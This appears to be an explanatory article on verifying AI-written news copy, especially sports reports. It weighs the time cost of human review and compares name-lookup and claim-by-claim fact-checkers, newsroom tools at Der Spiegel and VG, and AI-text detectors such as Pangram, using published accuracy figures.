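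European law may now encourage superficial reviews, because a publisher that wants to avoid an AI label has a reason to count a quick read as a review. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has required publishers to disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless it has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Veronika Macurova Krizova, who oversees responsible AI at Czech Television and helped draft the related code of practice, is sceptical about how the exception will work. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she said.

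### The case for reviewed AI copy

Publishers defend AI-assisted copy by saying it frees journalists for work only they can do. A McClatchy negotiator told the Bee's union that the company's tool lets journalists spend more time on original reporting instead of writing alternative versions of stories by hand. CJR suggests the tool may instead have added work, since reporters now have to look for mistakes they would never have made themselves.

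Both could be right, depending on the story. Suppose a reporter who watched Eastmere's win needs ten minutes to write the paragraph above from notes, and a model needs one. Checking six claims against the match record takes two minutes. Finding the league table, the video, the transfer notice, last season's squad page, the manager's appointment and the right moment in the recording takes another ten. The AI version then takes 13 minutes in total, three more than writing it by hand.

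If the paragraph contained only the six claims in the match record, the AI version would take three minutes, and the reporter might need five minutes to write the paragraph. These times are guesses, but AI copy should generally save the most time when one reliable record covers every claim.

The evidence for time savings is thin. The Reuters Institute cites a survey of 448 newsrooms by FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA, in which efficiency was the most common measure of success with AI and 42% reported saving time. The figure would be more convincing if it covered the whole process, since a newsroom can lose the time it saves on drafting to checking and corrections. It also doesn't measure accuracy.

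News Machines' *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust* argues that early limits, including having a journalist review everything sent to customers, spared AP the missteps that hurt other news organisations. That is plausible, and journalists can check AP's translations against the originals. But a lack of known scandals is weak evidence, because some errors never become public. *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) reports that when the outlet tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, an error got through despite safeguards. The Daily Beast also had the original stories to check against.

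Some publishers have a stronger case for using AI because they don't print what the model writes. Axios doesn't use generative AI to write its text, but its head of standards, Eileen O'Reilly, told CJR that she would love to have AI transcribe and summarise council and school board meetings that no reporter can attend. Reporters would then call people about anything that looked important. Those calls would catch an invented decision before it reached readers, but if the summary left out a real decision, the reporter wouldn't know to call anyone.

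## Software that checks names and claims before publication

Software can look up every claim in a story, which a reviewer with a few seconds per claim can't do. The simplest programs compare names with a database of who held which job and when. More complex ones check each statement against documents or web pages. Both kinds miss some errors and flag correct sentences, and reviewing those sentences takes up part of the time the software saves.

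### Looking up names in a database

The lookup needs a database that links each person to a team and a role, with start and end dates. The program then works in five steps:

1. Extract each combination of person, team and role from the story, such as "Ruth Tanner, Eastmere, manager".
2. Match the names to database entries, using the competition to tell a club's men's and women's teams apart.
3. Fetch every spell that the person has had in that role at that team.
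4. Test whether the match date d falls within one of the spells: start ≤ d, and either d ≤ end or the end date is blank.
5. Approve the claim if it does. Flag it as probably outdated if every spell ended before d, and send it to a person if there is no entry.

From She Kicks's report on the Women's FA Cup final, step 1 would extract "Gareth Taylor, Manchester City women, manager", with a match date of May 31, 2026. Taylor left the club in 2025, as Waugh pointed out, so an accurate database would show his job ending that year, and the program would flag the claim because the match came later. It would flag Matt Beard as Liverpool's manager for the same reason. It wouldn't catch the wrong score or the made-up quotations, because the database only records who held which job and when.

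The table uses the report's imaginary clubs to show where the lookup fails.

| Weak point | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Shared names | Two goalkeepers are called Petra Lind | The program checks the wrong one |
| Loans | Norhaven lends Lea Dahl to Eastmere until May | She has a current entry at both clubs, so the program approves either |
| Late updates | Eastmere dismisses its manager at noon, and the database changes the next day | An afternoon story naming the old manager passes |
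| Missing lower leagues | The database has no third-division squads | Every name goes to a person, or nobody checks any of them |

Late database updates are particularly dangerous because the program approves the error. A blank end date can mean that Tanner still has the job or that nobody has recorded her dismissal. If the database also stores the date each entry was last confirmed, the program can be set to approve only managers confirmed within the past week.

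The program also has to read the words around a name. "The former Eastmere goalkeeper Petra Lind" is correct after her transfer, but a program that extracts only "Lind, Eastmere, goalkeeper" will flag it as an error.

Even a perfect name lookup would catch only some of the errors newspapers print. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, sorted 234 corrections that their employer, the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, published between 2020 and 2023. The largest group, with 57 corrections, was wrong names of people, organisations, places and the like. Another 23 involved a wrong character with the same pronunciation, most often in a person's name. Together, these two groups make up about a third of the corrections. People wrote these articles, mostly about business, so the share could be quite different in AI-written sports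 copy.

The same approach works for some figures. According to *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, the British charity Full Fact has software that compares statistical claims with data from the Office for National Statistics.

### Checking a story claim by claim

Many sentences in a match report don't fit into a table of jobs. A claim-by-claim checker splits the story into short claims, retrieves evidence for each and has a language model judge whether the evidence supports it. "Okoro, a summer signing from Norhaven, headed the winner" would become three claims: Okoro joined in the summer, she came from Norhaven, and she scored the winner with a header.

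Splitting a text into separate claims is the most dependable step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers reviewed 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 texts. Only one misrepresented the original. Another 13 needed the surrounding text to make sense, as a claim like "She joined in July" would.

An early method of this type was FActScore, from 2023, one of the measures that Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, survey. It splits a model's text, originally a biography, into claims and checks them against Wikipedia:

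FActScore = supported claims / all claims

A story with 40 claims, two of them false, would score 95%. This score is useful for comparing models, but an editor needs to know which two claims are false. The score is still better than measures of word overlap, which would rate a report naming Tanner instead of Holm as almost identical to the correct one.

SAFE, from 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It runs a series of searches for each claim and judges the claim from the result snippets. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 621 sentences from AI-written research reports, and it judged 55.9% of them correctly. Labelling every sentence as supported would have been correct about 60% of the time. The test probably put SAFE at a disadvantage, because search snippets rarely settle scientific claims, though they may well contain match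 details such as the minute of a goal.

The researchers' own system reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions about them. It judged 83.4% of the sentences correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. With GPT-4.1 it cost $1.16 per claim, or about $46 for a story with 40 claims, which is far too much for a routine match report. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

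Huang and colleagues also asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge a set of test claims. The specialists got only 60.8% right on their own, but 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable systems. When a specialist was right and the system was wrong, the specialist kept the right answer about five times in six. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, so an editor near a deadline might accept a wrong verdict more often. The result still suggests that a checker is more useful if it shows its evidence as well as its verdict.

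Other checkers compare a text only with a document that the user supplies. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system that their company sells. It questions models from different providers and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. In November 2026 they reported a balanced accuracy of 79.5% on 29,320 claims from 11 test sets, level with the best published checker on the same test. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported claims a system accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches.

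One of the 11 sets pairs full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences. On this set, the system accepted 95% of the supported claims but caught only 33 of the 57 unsupported ones. One of its component models, used alone, caught 21. Much of the improvement came from checking the summary one sentence at a time, which supports splitting a story before checking it.

A simple rule for comparing numbers caught 29 unsupported claims across the whole test but also rejected 107 supported ones. A sports desk could run into the same problem, because a correct sentence can contain a number that isn't in the source. If the source gives the score as 4-1, "a three-goal win" is right, but the source has no 3 to match.

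A checker that works from a supplied document will also approve a story that faithfully repeats last season's squad page.

To check quotations, a model has to read the source closely. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested models on legal texts with planted errors. GPT-5 found more than 80% of the misquotations and misrepresented rulings, while weaker models found about half. In 39% of its actions, GPT-5 went back through court opinions it had already retrieved.

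### Tools that newsrooms have tried

The German magazine Der Spiegel has one of the world's largest fact-checking departments but publishes too many articles to check them all. The Online News Association's *Enhancing Fact-Checking with AI at Der Spiegel* describes a tool the department built for the first stage of its work. A fact-checker pastes in an article, and a model extracts the factual statements. Software checks each statement against the model's knowledge and web searches, then gives it a confidence score. People then investigate the statements with low scores.

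The tool was in beta when the Online News Association's *Der Spiegel Is Fact-checking With AI* (2024) publicised it in October 2024. The case study gives no accuracy figures. According to WAN-IFRA (2024), Der Spiegel also planned to let the tool search the magazine's own press database, which the fact-checking unit manages. Such an archive would be good for confirming old facts, but it would also contain years of articles naming managers who have since left their clubs, so the search would have to account for publication dates.

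*I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes automatic checks at VG, Norway's largest newspaper. One model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day, and a second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across all the newsrooms that use the system. Trattner doesn't report how many of the rejected suggestions were wrong, or how many wrong ones got through. VG's owner helps fund the research centre that Trattner directs.

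Developers at the German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk published br-data's *second-opinion*, a hallucination detector from a 2024 hackathon, with a warning that it was a proof of concept and not ready for production. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* describes a tool that finds claims worth checking and leaves the verdict to people. *FAccT-Checked* notes that few newsrooms have adopted verification tools widely, and that journalists often prefer familiar ones such as Google because in-house tools take effort to learn.

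### When the checker has the same outdated memory

A model might write that Ruth Tanner manages Eastmere, months after Birgit Holm replaced her. If the newsroom uses the same model to check that sentence, the check will probably miss the error, because both answers come from the same old articles. Another company's model may miss it too, since developers train on much of the same web text and its training data may also end before Holm took over. In that case, the second model's approval adds little evidence that the sentence is true.

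A tool like Der Spiegel's could make this worse, because it sends people only the statements with low confidence scores. If the claim that Tanner is still the manager gets a high score, nobody checks it unless the web search results cast doubt on it.

Models are weak checkers without a lookup even when nothing has gone out of date. Iwamoto and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 147 real errors from Nikkei's corrections, without access to any outside source, and asked it to mark the wrong words. They measured the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) and recall (the share of errors found):

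F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 scored 16.9% on real errors that had got past Nikkei's editors, compared with 52% on errors that the researchers had made by swapping words automatically. The real errors were probably harder than average because editors had already missed them, but they are also the errors that a newspaper needs software to catch.

Giving the checker evidence helps only if the checker uses it. In June 2026, Sun, Shang and colleagues tested this with seven models in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*. They first asked each model repeatedly whether a claim was true, without any evidence, and treated it as confident if it always gave the same answer. Then they supplied either accurate evidence or a version they had altered to support the wrong answer.

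| Model's answer before reading | Evidence supplied | Right after reading, across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and wrong | Accurate | 25% to 44% |
| Confident and wrong, about an event after its training | Accurate | 24% to 95% |
| Confident and right | Altered | 30% to 72% |

In the first test, even the best model rejected accurate evidence more than half the time when it was confident of the wrong answer. All seven models accepted such evidence more often when they had been unsure, though for one the difference was tiny. A change of manager falls between the first two rows, because the model learned a definite answer in training and the change came later.

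A model that readily accepts new information isn't necessarily a good checker. Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, scored highest in the second row, at 95%, but lowest in the third. It accepted both new information and altered evidence. DeepSeek-V3 had the best overall balance, and larger Llama models did better than smaller ones. Most of the seven models are small or old by now, so current ones should do better, but a newsroom would have to test its own checker in the same way to be sure.

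A model's accuracy also depends on the quality of the evidence it is given. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 15 models could rate more than 6,000 claims on the six-point scale used by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Without outside sources, standard models had an average F1 score of about 0.1 to 0.3 across the ratings. Web search improved the scores moderately. With summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model reached 0.90.

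Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, so a model that found the right summary only had to copy the verdict. The experiment therefore tests the value of a good record more than the models' judgement. That is still useful to a sports desk, where it is fine for the checker to copy the manager's name from an official, dated page. The safest rule is to approve a name only if such a page supports it, however confident the model is.

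### How many flags are right

Suppose a story contains 40 claims, two of them false. A checker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On average it will produce

2 × 0.80 = 1.6 correct flags

38 × 0.05 = 1.9 false alarms

Only 1.6 of 3.5 flags, or 46%, are right. The checker wrongly flags only one true claim in 20, but there are many more true claims than false ones. A story with no errors will still get two false alarms on average.

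An editor who looks up only the flagged claims can still find 80% of the errors with about 9% of the work of checking all 40. But Hobbs and Hinson point out that people learn to ignore a checker that raises false alarms, and an editor who dismisses flags out of habit will dismiss some correct ones.

Applying measured rates to the same 40 claims gives these averages:

| Checker | False claims caught | True claims wrongly flagged | Correct flags per story | False alarms per story | Share of flags that are right |
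|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 46% |
| GauntletScore, news summaries | 58% | 5% | 1.2 | 1.9 | 38% |
| GauntletScore, average of 11 test sets | 77% | 18% | 1.5 | 6.9 | 18% |
| Huang and colleagues' system with GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | 1.6 | 3.1 | 34% |
| SAFE | 80% | 59% | 1.6 | 22.6 | 7% |

The rates in the last two rows are calculated from published precision and recall on research reports. In all the tests, a claim counts as false if the evidence doesn't support it, so some of the "false" claims may be true. The example is therefore slightly optimistic but realistic. SAFE caught as many false claims as the best system here, and its poor accuracy came almost entirely from rejecting true ones.

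The share of a checker's flags that are correct rises when a text contains more errors. *To Err Is Human* (2025) ran a checker on 60 published AI research papers, and reviewers confirmed 263 of its 316 flags, or 83%. In a separate test, it found only 60% of the errors that the researchers had planted. The 83% was high largely because the papers averaged more than four confirmed mistakes each. A newspaper should therefore be wary of a supplier that quotes only the share of correct flags, particularly if the test used error-filled copy.

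If the checker in the example misses errors independently, it has a 64% chance of catching both errors in the story (0.8²), a 32% chance of catching only one and a 4% chance of catching neither. An editor who trusted it completely would publish more than a third of such stories with at least one error.

Misses often aren't independent. If both errors are players from last season's squad, a checker with that squad in memory may miss both. In the extreme case, it catches both errors 80% of the time and neither the other 20%. It still catches 1.6 errors on average, but the chance of missing both rises from 4% to 20%.

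### AI-text detectors

Detectors such as Pangram estimate whether a model or a person wrote a text, but they don't check whether the text is true. Pangram rated two Clickout articles as entirely AI-generated. Waugh found made-up quotations in one and reported no factual mistake in the text of the other.

Pangram almost never labels human writing as AI-generated, though the evidence for its AI labels is weaker. Even if every label were correct, checking only flagged articles would miss many errors. Russell and colleagues found hallucinated claims in 41% of flagged articles and 5% of the rest. At those rates, if a detector flagged 90 of 1,000 newspaper articles, about 37 flagged articles and 46 unflagged ones would contain such a claim.

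This estimate is rough, because it is based on only five human-labelled articles and assumes that partly AI-generated articles have as many errors as fully AI-generated ones. It suggests that a detector can help an editor decide which stories to check first, since a flagged story is about eight times as likely to contain such a claim. But an editor who checked only flagged stories would miss more than half of the affected ones.

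A detector is more directly useful for enforcing a ban on AI or exposing a fake freelancer. In September 2026 Press Gazette launched Made by Humans, which combines Pangram with the image checker Identifai and can warn editors inside their publishing system. In Press Gazette's survey of more than 200 publishers, editors and journalists, 64% said their publication had no reliable way to check for unauthorised AI use, and 87% thought a "human-made" guarantee would increase readers' trust (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*).

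Press Gazette has a commercial interest in these answers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*, reports that the outlet now says it may be the first independently verified as human-made. The certificate, however, comes from Press Gazette's own joint venture. Nikkei's 234 corrections also show that human authorship does not guarantee accuracy.

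Newsrooms that use AI openly have less reason to check whether AI wrote a text. At the Norwegian daily Bergens Tidende, AI writes short versions of finished stories, and reporters check them. Jan Stian Vold, its development editor, told Trattner that about one in ten needs a fix and that the problem is almost never a hallucination. A good AI-text detector would flag nearly all of these texts, including the nine in ten that Vold thinks are fine.
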